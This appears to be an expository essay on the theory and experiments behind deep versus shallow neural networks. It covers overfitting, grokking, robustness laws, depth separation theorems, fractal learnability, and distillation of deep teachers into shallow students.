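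Kornowski and colleagues also ran experiments between the two extremes, on 500 and 2,000 examples. Overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension grew relative to the number of examples. Increasing the number of hidden units from 50 to 3,000 made almost no difference, and networks with two hidden layers behaved much like those with one. In this task, the damage from noise depends on the dimension of the data. However, the task is easy for shallow networks, because the rule is constant and leaves a second hidden layer nothing to represent.

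### A task on which two-layer networks succeed

Some two-layer networks fit their training data exactly and still generalise almost perfectly. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained such networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13, and the full addition table has 9,409 entries. Trained on about half of such a table, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay, a network reached 100% accuracy on the other half. It fitted the training data first, while its test accuracy stayed low, and test accuracy jumped much later, a delay known as grokking.

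Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task. The network receives the numbers a and b as two lists of 97 inputs, each with a single 1 marking the number, and its hidden units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Hidden unit k computes

(cos(2πka/97 + φₖ) + cos(2πkb/97 + ψₖ))²

where φₖ and ψₖ are random shifts. Multiplying out the square produces several waves, one of which depends only on the sum: cos(2πk(a + b)/97 + φₖ + ψₖ). The weight from unit k to the output for answer s is cos(2πks/97 + φₖ + ψₖ). The product of these two cosines contains the term

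½·cos(2πk(a + b − s)/97)

For the correct answer, a + b − s is a multiple of 97, so every unit contributes ½. For a wrong answer, units with different k contribute positive and negative amounts, which cancel. The remaining waves keep their random shifts, so they largely cancel if there are enough units. Training finds weights of nearly this form.

Modular addition has several advantages over images. Its labels contain no errors, and the number 60 always has the same input code, whereas a cat can appear in any position, size or light. When the network trains on half the table, it uses each input weight in about 48 examples. The rule also suits the architecture, because each hidden unit adds a quantity that depends on a to one that depends on b, then applies a single nonlinear step. The same construction works for any rule of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo 97.

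Rules that mix the two numbers in other ways can be much harder to learn. On a³ + ab² + b, the network's test accuracy never rose above 1%, about the same as guessing, even when it trained on 90% of the table. Transformers failed on this rule too. For a² + ab + b², the network needed more than 95% of the table to reach full accuracy. Whether a two-layer network generalises therefore depends heavily on the rule behind the data, and the claim that shallow networks generalise poorly is about tasks such as image and speech recognition.

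Liu and Lu showed that one network can memorise wrong labels and learn the rule at the same time. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the addition table modulo 113 and replaced up to 80% of the training labels with wrong answers. At 80%, about 1,280 labels were correct and more than 5,000 were wrong. The trained network did poorly on test pairs. Liu and Lu then filtered each hidden unit's weights to keep only the strongest frequency, and the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on the test pairs. The discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The filter relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves. Removing whole units, which doesn't require this knowledge, helped much less.

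### How smooth an interpolating function can be

Another suspicion is that a network that fits its data with few units must change sharply between training points. This sharpness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in output to the distance between two inputs. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that for most datasets, a two-layer network with m hidden units can fit n examples only if L is at least of order √(n/m). Under this conjecture, ignoring constants, a network with 500 units that fits 50,000 examples would have an L of at least 10, and an L of 1 would require at least 50,000 units.

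Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general version for noisy labels and networks of any depth, provided the weights are not extremely large. The idea is to count functions. On high-dimensional data such as random points on a sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. If the labels are random and equal to +1 or −1, the function can therefore match at least one of the two with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²) per example, and it matches all n labels with a probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited size can produce roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², or equivalently

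L ≥ √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, which gives √(n/m).

The counting argument fails if weights can be arbitrarily large, because a few parameters might then produce any number of different functions. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that the law still holds for two-layer ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, on random inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution. Each hidden unit creates a crease in the function, where the slope changes abruptly across a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel except where they cross, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L. L therefore limits every unit's effect, however large the original weights are, so the counting argument works again.

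Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with two hidden layers and unbounded weights that break the law. This is a real difference between one hidden layer and two, but it is a poor explanation for better accuracy on images, because with weights of ordinary size the bound depends on the number of parameters and not on how they are arranged in layers. Having enough parameters also does not guarantee a smooth fit. Peter (2026) extends the law to inputs with heavier tails in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, and cites an analysis in which networks with an untrained hidden layer remained sensitive to small input changes at every size.

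Smoothness is also a different property from low test error. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump on each training point:

f(x) = g(‖x − x₁‖)·y₁ + … + g(‖x − xₙ‖)·yₙ

Here g falls gently from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about √2 apart, so the bumps don't interfere, and the function fits any labels with a small Lipschitz constant. But it outputs zero at nearly every new input, even if the labels follow a simple rule. Shmalo gives a two-layer ReLU network with 2n hidden units that also fits the labels smoothly in this setting. Conversely, an interpolating function can be very steep and still have low test error, because the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, while test error is an average over inputs. Mallinar and colleagues point out that in low dimensions, a function that overfits benignly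 has to be spiky, because it must return to the right answer within a short distance of each wrong label.

### Which solution training finds

A network that fits the training images exactly can have almost any test accuracy, because a wide enough two-layer network can memorise the training images together with any labels for the test images. When trained by gradient descent without the test labels, the small Inception network and the two-layer network both fit the training images exactly, but the Inception network generalises much better. The question is why training leads the two networks to such different solutions.

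## Functions that only deep networks represent compactly

One possible reason why training leads the two networks to different solutions is that the right solution does not fit into a shallow network of practical size. This is the oldest explanation for the advantage of depth. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some functions need few units in a deep network but exponentially many in a shallow one.
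2. Tasks such as image and speech recognition involve functions of this kind.
3. Therefore, shallow networks make more errors on new images and speech.

Mathematicians have proved the first premise, but the second is disputed. Even if both are true, the conclusion follows only with further assumptions about training.

### Folding an interval

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a short proof of the first premise for inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1. It uses a tent-shaped function that two hidden units can compute:

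T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The graph of T(T(x)) has two of these tents, because T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 while x covers the first half, and covers it again in reverse while x covers the second half. Each further application of T doubles the number of tents in the same way, so k applications produce a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces. A network with k hidden layers of two units each can compute this sawtooth.

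A shallow network cannot multiply pieces in this way. For one-dimensional inputs, each ReLU unit changes slope at a single point, and the output layer only adds the units, so m hidden units produce at most m + 1 pieces. With k = 10, the deep network has 20 units, while a shallow one needs at least 1,023. Adding a second hidden layer removes the need for most of these units, because the second layer can apply a 32-piece sawtooth to the output of a 32-piece sawtooth in the first, which gives 1,024 pieces.

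| k | Straight pieces | Units with k hidden layers | Units sufficient with two hidden layers | Minimum units with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 64 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2,048 | 1,048,575 |

More generally, Telgarsky showed that l layers of m ReLU units produce at most (2m)ˡ linear pieces. The number of layers is in the exponent because composing functions multiplies their pieces, while adding functions only adds them.

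A small shallow network cannot even approximate the sawtooth closely. Suppose the labels are the sawtooth's values at n = 1,024 evenly spaced points, where it alternates between 0 and 1. A function with t pieces crosses ½ fewer than 2t times, so it divides the points into at most 2t runs of consecutive points with the same prediction. Because the labels alternate, at least a third of the predictions are wrong in any run of three or more points. The overall error is therefore at least (n − 4t)/(3n), which is 20% for a network with 100 hidden units.

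*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to inputs of any dimension and to many kinds of unit, including those in convolutional networks. For every k, some function computed by a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units differs by at least 1/64 on average from any function that a ReLU network with k layers and 2ᵏ units can compute. Zhao describes the value of this type of result as conceptual, in that it establishes that depth can be exponentially more efficient than width for certain explicit functions.

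### Adding one layer

The sawtooth becomes harder as the number of folds grows. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, instead let the input dimension d grow and compared one hidden layer with two. They proved that there are positive constants c and C such that, for every d > C, some function g and some probability distribution over inputs have both of these properties:

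- g takes values between −2 and 2, is zero at distances greater than C√d from the origin, and equals the output of a network with two hidden layers whose width is at most a constant times d^(19/4).
- Every network f with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c. In symbols, E[(f(x) − g(x))²] ≥ c.

The constant in the width depends on the activation function. The theorem covers ReLU and the other usual activation functions, and it allows the shallow network to have weights of any size. It does not give values for c and C, so it cannot be used to calculate the number of units for images of a particular size.

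The function g depends almost entirely on the distance of x from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute it easily. The first layer approximates the square of each input number, and the sum of these squares is the squared distance. The second layer then applies a function of one variable to that sum.

The proof that networks with one hidden layer cannot represent some functions compactly uses the Fourier transform, which decomposes a function into waves. Each hidden unit responds to the input along only one direction, so its waves all point along a single line. Weighting by the input distribution thickens this line into a tube. In high dimensions, a tube covers only an exponentially small fraction of the possible directions at high frequencies. A function that depends only on distance from the origin has waves spread evenly over all directions. If its high-frequency waves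 are strong, a shallow network needs exponentially many hidden units to cover them, because each unit contributes only one tube.

Multiplication gives a simpler example. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, showed that four units with a smooth activation function σ can multiply two numbers:

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / (4σ″(0))

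Four hidden units with a smooth nonlinear activation σ can approximate the product of two numbers u and v by computing σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u), provided σ has a nonzero second derivative at 0. The constant and linear terms of σ cancel, leaving a multiple of (u + v)² − (u − v)², which is 4uv, plus higher-order terms. Shrinking the inputs and rescaling the output makes the approximation as accurate as desired. A deep network can multiply 16 numbers by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs until one remains. This takes 15 multiplications, or 60 units in four hidden layers. A network with a single hidden layer provably needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, which is 65,536 for n = 16.

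The theorem is about multiplying to arbitrary accuracy, which a learner may not need. If the 16 numbers are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their product is usually tiny, and a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 3⁻¹⁶, or about one in 43 million. If the inputs are bits instead, a single sigmoid unit can multiply any number of them, because the product is 1 only when the sum equals the number of bits.

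For a decade, nobody could prove that a network with more than one hidden layer sometimes needs exponentially more width than a deeper network of fixed depth. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved this for every additional layer. For each k ≥ 2, a network with k hidden layers and width of order d⁴ computes a function that networks with k − 1 hidden layers cannot approximate to a squared error below 1/24 unless their width exceeds 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)). The inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and scaling them down to ordinary size makes the function exponentially steep. Removing this extreme scale would be difficult, because a similar theorem about well-behaved functions for deeper networks would also solve long-standing open problems about circuits made of threshold gates.

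### From network size to test error

These theorems concern the number of units needed to represent a function, but a shallow network never needs more than n hidden units to fit n training examples, however complicated the rule behind them. A shallow network with 100 units can fit 100 of the 1,024 alternating points, but it has too few linear pieces to avoid getting at least 20% of all the points wrong. A wide enough shallow network could represent the whole sawtooth, but the results so far don't show whether training on 100 points would produce it.

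In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on width and measured how many training examples are needed. They assumed that training favours small weights, as it does with weight decay. Specifically, any network that fits the data better than the learned one has a larger sum of squared weights. Each input is a pair of random d-dimensional unit vectors, and its label is a sawtooth function with 3d cycles, applied to √d times the vectors' inner product.

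With one hidden layer, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples grows exponentially with d. With two hidden layers, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough to reach a squared error of ε with high probability. This number is polynomial in d but grows quickly, since doubling d multiplies it by 32,768. Parkinson and colleagues expect sharper proofs to lower it.

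The proof explains how a shallow network can fit the training data and still generalise badly:

1. Any two-layer network close to the true function has an exponentially large sum of squared weights.
2. Some two-layer network fits all n training examples with a sum of squared weights that is only slightly more than proportional to n when d is large.
3. A learner that prefers small weights will therefore choose a network at least as cheap as the one in step 2, which cannot be close to the true function unless n is exponentially large.

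Parkinson and colleagues also proved that whatever a learner of this type can learn from polynomially many examples with one hidden layer, it can also learn from polynomially many with two. This is consistent with Neyshabur's result that a fully connected network with nine hidden layers did worse than one with two, because the theorem only compares one hidden layer with two and assumes that training finds a fit with small weights. They describe the effect of the training process itself as a major open question.

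### Functions that deep networks can represent but not learn

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) examines whether gradient descent finds the compact deep solution when one exists. Its tasks use fractals, shapes that contain smaller copies of themselves. The simplest is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples come from the 2ⁿ pieces that remain, and negative examples from the parts removed.

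A deep network can undo this construction by folding. Each block of layers places the copies on top of one another and discards the points in the gap, so the next block can process all the copies at once. For a fractal made from r copies in d dimensions, 2n hidden layers of width 5dr (10 for the Cantor set) are enough to classify every example correctly. A network with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows exponentially with n.

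Whether a shallow network can classify most examples correctly depends on which rounds remove the negative examples. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz measured this with an approximation curve P(j), the share of examples that are either positive or removed in the first j rounds. Half of all examples are positive, so P(0) = ½, and P(n) = 1 because every negative example has been removed by the last round, n. A network with only enough layers for j rounds can achieve an error of 1 − P(j). A few layers therefore already reduce the error when the negative examples are spread evenly over the rounds (a "coarse" distribution). If they are all removed in the last round (a "fine" distribution), P stays at ½ until then, and a network that is too shallow can do little better than guess.

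For the Cantor set, they proved that P also controls the first step of training. Consider a network with t layers of width k, counting the output layer, and random starting weights of a particular form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slope of the average loss with respect to every weight is at most

5·(P(n′) − ½), for any n′ below n with n′ > ln(4tk²/δ)/ln(3/2)

For the fine distribution, P(n′) is ½, so the slope is exactly zero. For example, a network with 88 hidden layers of 100 units can represent the Cantor set with 44 rounds, but the formula gives a probability of at least 90% that gradient descent on the average loss will not move from its starting point.

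Each unit changes slope at a random place, and after 43 rounds the remaining pieces cover less than one ten-millionth of the interval, so most likely no unit changes slope inside any of them. The network is then linear on each piece, and the effects of the positive and negative examples on its weights cancel out, which makes the slope of the loss zero. Training on random batches still moves the weights somewhat, but the loss is flat almost everywhere, so Malach and Shalev-Shwartz consider success very unlikely.

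Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments are consistent with this for most fractals. They trained networks of different depths on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds. On the coarse distribution, deeper networks were more accurate, and a wide enough network of depth 5 made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as the distributions became finer. On the fine version of another fractal, the Vicsek fractal, networks of every depth scored only slightly above 50%. The exception was the Sierpinski triangle, which wide networks learned equally well from coarse and fine distributions, perhaps because five rounds with three copies each produce relatively few pieces.

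In these tasks, depth helps only when shallow networks already do better than chance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved this for Cantor distributions and conjectured that it holds generally. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a broader version for inputs of fixed dimension. Gradient descent on a deep network cannot make meaningful progress in a reasonable number of steps if even very wide networks with two hidden layers do essentially no better than a constant output.

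Gradient descent cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth when it is converted to labels of +1 and −1, which form alternating stripes of width h. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight depends on the average, over inputs, of the label times a quantity that varies smoothly with the input x, so the contributions of neighbouring stripes nearly cancel. If that quantity is x itself, the average has size h/2. This is about 0.0005 with 1,024 stripes and 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ with 2⁵⁰ stripes, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. A deep network can represent the sawtooth with a few dozen units, but the slopes provide almost no information about which weights those units need.

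The theorem applies only to differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and to gradients averaged over the whole distribution. Malach and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent on single examples can in principle carry out any efficient learning algorithm. The theorem also does not cover Eldan and Shamir's function, because shallow networks seem able to approximate that function slightly better than chance.

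### Functions that deep networks can both represent and learn

A stronger argument for depth uses a function that shallow networks cannot approximate well and that deep networks demonstrably learn. According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), earlier proofs of this kind compared only two-layer with three-layer networks. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, gave the first such proof for networks whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input dimension.

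One such function takes 1,024 inputs, each +1 or −1, and is a weighted sum of ten levels. The first level is the sum of the products of neighbouring pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … . The second sums the products of neighbouring groups of four, and the group size keeps doubling until the tenth level, which is the product of all 1,024 inputs. Each level contributes a tenth of the function's mean square.

Networks with a fixed number of layers cannot capture the upper levels. Ren and colleagues proved that, with polynomial width, smooth activation functions and moderate weights, such networks behave almost like low-degree polynomials. When the input dimension is large enough, their root-mean-square error on these functions is at least ¼, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The proof doesn't cover ReLU.

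A deep network can learn the function one level at a time. With 1,024 inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products, too many to test, but only 523,776 pairs. Once the first layer has identified the pairs that matter, the next layer only has to test combinations of those. The number of examples and the training time are polynomial in the input dimension. However, the method trains one layer at a time with a special form of coordinate descent, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would succeed.

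This example fits the conjecture of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, because a shallow network can get a tenth of the function from the products of pairs, while the remaining levels still require depth. Trained deep networks could therefore plausibly have an advantage on tasks where shallow networks do moderately well.

### Whether images and speech require such functions

The evidence for the second premise is much weaker. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued from physics that real data are far simpler than arbitrary data. An arbitrary rule for classifying greyscale photographs of a million pixels would need a separate answer for each of 256^1,000,000 possible images, but physical processes tend to involve symmetry, interactions between neighbours and polynomials of degree two to four. These properties explain why small networks can be enough, but not why they should be deep, since a shallow network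 can also compute a product of two to four numbers with few units. Their argument for depth depends on a separate claim that the processes generating the data are hierarchical.

Many of the proofs use functions that oscillate rapidly or are extremely steep, and it is unclear whether recognising a cat involves such functions. Safran cites a theorem that two-layer networks of polynomial width can approximate any function of limited steepness to any fixed accuracy when the inputs are uniform on a cube. The input distribution matters, however, and photographs are far from uniformly distributed. Safran also cites an exponential separation on the unit ball for functions whose steepness does not grow with the dimension, if the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large.

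Shallow networks can classify images much better than chance, which rules out the most extreme form of the premise. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network scored five times the chance level on CIFAR-10. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained convolutional networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10 and found that performance improved gradually, as it had on their coarse fractals. They also cite results on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where a network with one hidden layer included the correct class among its five best guesses 25% of the time and a three-layer network did so 60% of the time. Random guesses among the 1,000 classes would succeed 0.5% of the time.

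Two explanations fit these scores. The rest of the task may involve functions that no shallow network of practical size can represent, or a suitable shallow network may exist but training on the labels fails to find it. Training a shallow network to imitate a deep one can help distinguish between these explanations, because an accurate copy would show that a shallow network of practical size can represent the deep network's function.

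## Training a shallow network to copy a deep one

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of on the original labels. Ba and Caruana used it to train shallow students on the outputs of deep teachers. If such a student becomes as accurate as a deep network, the shallow network can represent an accurate solution, so its worse results on ordinary labels must arise because training on those labels doesn't find one. A student's failure is harder to interpret because, as Urban and colleagues point out, it may fall short only because it was not trained well enough.

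### Copying scores instead of labels

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Ba and Caruana trained their students to reproduce the logits themselves, by minimising

L = (1/2T)·(‖g(x₁) − z(x₁)‖² + … + ‖g(x_T) − z(x_T)‖²)

where g(x) is the student's list of outputs for input x, z(x) is the teacher's list of logits, and T is the number of examples. Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995, so a student trained on probabilities gains almost nothing by getting the first two right. With logits, an error of a given size costs the same for every class. The student therefore also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, for instance that a certain cat looks more like a dog than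 like a lorry. Logits gave better students than the other two losses that Ba and Caruana tried, both of which used probabilities.

Very wide shallow networks took weeks to train, so Ba and Caruana inserted a narrow layer of k linear units before the hidden layer. This replaces the weight matrix W with a product UV:

g(x) = β·ReLU(UVx)

Here β holds the output weights. For speech, with 1,845 inputs, 400,000 hidden units and k = 250, the number of weights before the hidden layer falls from 738 million to about 100 million. The linear layer restricts which matrices W the network can use and adds no representational power, because multiplying U by V after training gives an ordinary two-layer network.

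### Speech

For TIMIT, Ba and Caruana used an ensemble of nine convolutional networks as the teacher and averaged their logits. They had no additional recordings from the same source, so they reused the inputs of the 1.1 million training examples and replaced the labels with the teacher's logits. The table shows phone error rates.

| Network | Trained on labels | Trained on the ensemble's logits |
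|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | 21.9% | Not reported |
| Convolution and pooling, then three layers | 19.5% | Not reported |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | 18.5% | |

The smaller student matches the fully connected network with three hidden layers. Ba and Caruana list both at about 12 million parameters, although the student's layer sizes, including the linear layer, add up to only about 4 million. The larger student has 180 million parameters and comes within half a point of the single convolutional network, which has 13 million. Changing the targets and removing dropout lowered the larger student's error by 3.6 points, with the architecture and inputs unchanged.

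This counts against a representational explanation of the gap on TIMIT. A network with one hidden layer can represent a function about as accurate as the deep networks', and it needs at most about 14 times as many parameters, far less than the exponential increase in depth separation theorems. Ba and Caruana also found that students kept improving when they learned from more accurate teachers, which suggests that even the smaller students had not reached the limit of their capacity.

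Ba and Caruana compared a shallow network trained on logits with deep networks trained on labels, but they did not test a deep student trained on the same logits. It might have done better still, so the experiment does not show that depth stops helping once the targets are good.

The inputs also limit how far the result extends. Engineers designed the TIMIT features by hand. Each 25-millisecond window of sound becomes 123 numbers, which are the energies in 40 frequency bands, the total energy, and the first and second derivatives of all of these over time. Fifteen neighbouring windows make up the 1,845 inputs. This preprocessing may replace computation that a network would otherwise need its early layers to do. The deep networks received the same features, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about how shallow networks would perform on raw sound.

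### Images

On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana used their network with one convolutional layer as the student. Its test error was 21.8% when trained on labels and 14.2% when trained on the logits of an ensemble of four deep convolutional networks, which had an error of 11.0%. Unlike the speech students, this student had the advantages of a million extra unlabelled photographs and about 33 times as many parameters as one of its teachers.

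Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit on the students' size and a stronger teacher, an ensemble of 16 deep convolutional networks with 93.8% test accuracy. They randomly distorted the training images and stored enough of them for 160 passes through the training set, along with the ensemble's logits for each image. Every student saw the same images in the same order. They again tuned each architecture and size separately. They trained the students without dropout or weight decay, because both lowered accuracy by several points.

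| Student | Hidden layers | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fully connected | 2 | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 66.8% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| Fully connected | 5 | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 2 | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 3 | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
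| 3 convolutional layers | 4 | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 5 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Here, students of every depth learned from the same targets, a control that the speech experiment lacked. Distillation helped the shallowest convolutional network most. At 10 million parameters, it raised the accuracy of the network with one convolutional layer from 84.6% to 87.3%, and that of networks with two to four by about one point. The gap between one and four convolutional layers shrank only from 7.2 points to 5.3. The largest student with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than the smallest with two, which had about a thirtieth of the parameters.

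Urban and colleagues concluded that networks for this task need to be both deep and convolutional if their size is limited. The size limit is severe for fully connected students. A convolutional layer with 50 filters produces 51,200 outputs across every position in a 32-by-32 image. A fully connected layer that copied it directly would need 51,200 × 3,072, or about 157 million, weights, nearly all of them zero. A limit of 31.6 million parameters therefore rules out direct copying, but not necessarily a more efficient method.

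### What a failed copy shows

A student network often fails to copy its teacher even when both have the same architecture. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and then distilled it into another network of the same design. The student could have copied the teacher perfectly by having the same weights, but the two networks chose the same class for only 79% of the images used for distillation after 300 epochs, and 83% after 5,000.

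To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones:

θ = λ·θ_teacher + (1 − λ)·θ_random

Training ended in a poor solution with λ at 0.25 or below, but found an almost perfect copy at 0.375. The obstacle was therefore finding good weights, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser removed it. By the same reasoning, a shallow student that disagrees with a deep teacher may still be able to represent the teacher's function.

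There is direct evidence of this problem for fully connected students on CIFAR-10. *Variational Information Distillation for Knowledge Transfer* (2019) distils a 40-layer convolutional network into a student with five fully connected layers. With 4,096 units per layer, the student reached 70.6% when trained on labels and 70.4% with ordinary distillation. The same student reached 85.2% when training also made its hidden layers informative about the teacher's. In this method, a small auxiliary network predicts each value t in the teacher's hidden layers from the student's hidden layer s, and the student's loss includes the penalty

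log σ + (t − μ(s))² / (2σ²)

where μ(s) is the prediction. Training also adjusts σ, separately for each group of teacher features, so features that the student cannot predict end up with a large σ and count for little.

The 15-point gain came from a change in training alone. A version with 1,024 units per layer, or about 5 million parameters judging by its layer sizes, reached 78.6%, beating Urban and colleagues' best fully connected student, which was six times as large. The accuracy of their fully connected students is therefore not the limit of what such networks can represent. Neyshabur drew a similar conclusion from the β-lasso network, which has two fully connected hidden layers and was equally accurate without a teacher, although it started out much larger. Neither experiment used a network with a single hidden layer, so Urban and colleagues' 70.2% remains the relevant figure for that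 case.

The gap among convolutional students is stronger but not conclusive evidence for a representational limit, because these students trained well and the differences are consistent across sizes. The students might still have improved with longer training. Urban and colleagues stopped when accuracy on their validation images had not improved for 30 epochs, but Neyshabur's shallow convolutional network gained three points between 400 and 4,000 epochs. A very accurate teacher can also be a poor choice for a small student. In experiments with two-hidden-layer networks, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a student 256 units wide first improved and then got worse as its teacher grew.

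Ba and Caruana's speech results show that a shallow network can be as accurate as a deep one, and accuracy is what matters for explaining test error. The shallow network may still compute a different function, since two networks that are each right on 80% of examples may agree on as few as 60%.

### Shallower transformers

More recent work distils transformers, and there too a student can have many fewer layers than its teacher before accuracy drops much. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a 12-layer teacher is 84.5% accurate at judging how two sentences are logically related. With one of the matching methods tested, students with nine, six and three layers reach 83.2%, 82.3% and 79.4%. *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that students of the language model Llama-3-8B do slightly worse on two question-answering tests with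 16 layers, half the original number, and decline sharply with fewer.

Comparisons of the layers' outputs suggest how this is possible. DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as its teacher, GPT-2. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), its last layer resembles GPT-2's last layer more closely than it resembles the GPT-2 layer with the same number, so the student compresses the whole computation instead of stopping halfway. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) finds that when a teacher and a shallower student continue a sequence of numbers, one student layer does the work of two successive teacher layers.

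These results show that trained transformers have more layers than their functions require, but they are weak evidence about networks with one hidden layer, because even a single transformer layer contains several nonlinear steps. In the sentence task, the students also started from copies of the teacher's weights, the kind of head start that made the difference in Stanton and colleagues' experiment. *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer* (2026) replaces 28 layers with one block applied repeatedly. This reduces the number of distinct layers but keeps a sequence of steps, so it does not remove the depth that matters for folding or composing functions.

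### Why the teacher's outputs help

The student networks trained on speech received no new inputs, but the teacher's logits gave them more information per example than the labels did. A TIMIT label identifies one of 183 classes, whereas the teacher outputs a number for each class. Ba and Caruana suggest that the teacher's outputs also reduce the effect of wrong labels and reflect uncertainty about ambiguous sounds. Their shallow networks overfitted when trained on labels, but not when trained on logits.

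A teacher's outputs can carry information about points missing from the student's training data, even when the labels are random. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gave random points in the plane one of three random labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to memorise them. They then trained students of the same design on 60% of the points. Students trained only on the labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, close to chance, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50%. The probabilities describe the shape of the teacher's function around each point, and that shape depends on the other points the teacher memorised.

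The gains on TIMIT must come from how the teacher generalises rather than from answers it memorised, because the test speakers were new to the teacher as well. An experiment with an untrained network indicates that part of this benefit comes from architecture alone. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, trained a fully connected network with three wide layers on ImageNet while pushing its hidden layers to represent similarities between images as an 18-layer ResNet does. The correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 43.0% of images, up from 34.1% without this constraint. When the ResNet's weights were still random, the figure was 39.5%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on training the ResNet. Both results are far below the trained ResNet's own 89.2%.

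The speech teacher had no data besides the labelled examples, so the extra information in its logits must likewise come from those examples and from the way the deep networks learn. Those networks also used convolution, and the teacher averaged nine models, so we cannot attribute the extra information to depth alone.

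## Hierarchical data and the number of examples needed

Deep networks may generalise better than shallow ones from the same examples because natural data consist of parts within parts. A street scene contains cars, a car contains wheels, and a wheel contains curves and edges. A function is hierarchical if it combines simple functions over several levels, each depending on only a few variables. For example, a rule for recognising street scenes might use edges to detect wheels, and wheels to detect cars. A deep network could learn such a rule one level at a time, while a shallow network would have to learn the whole rule in a single step.

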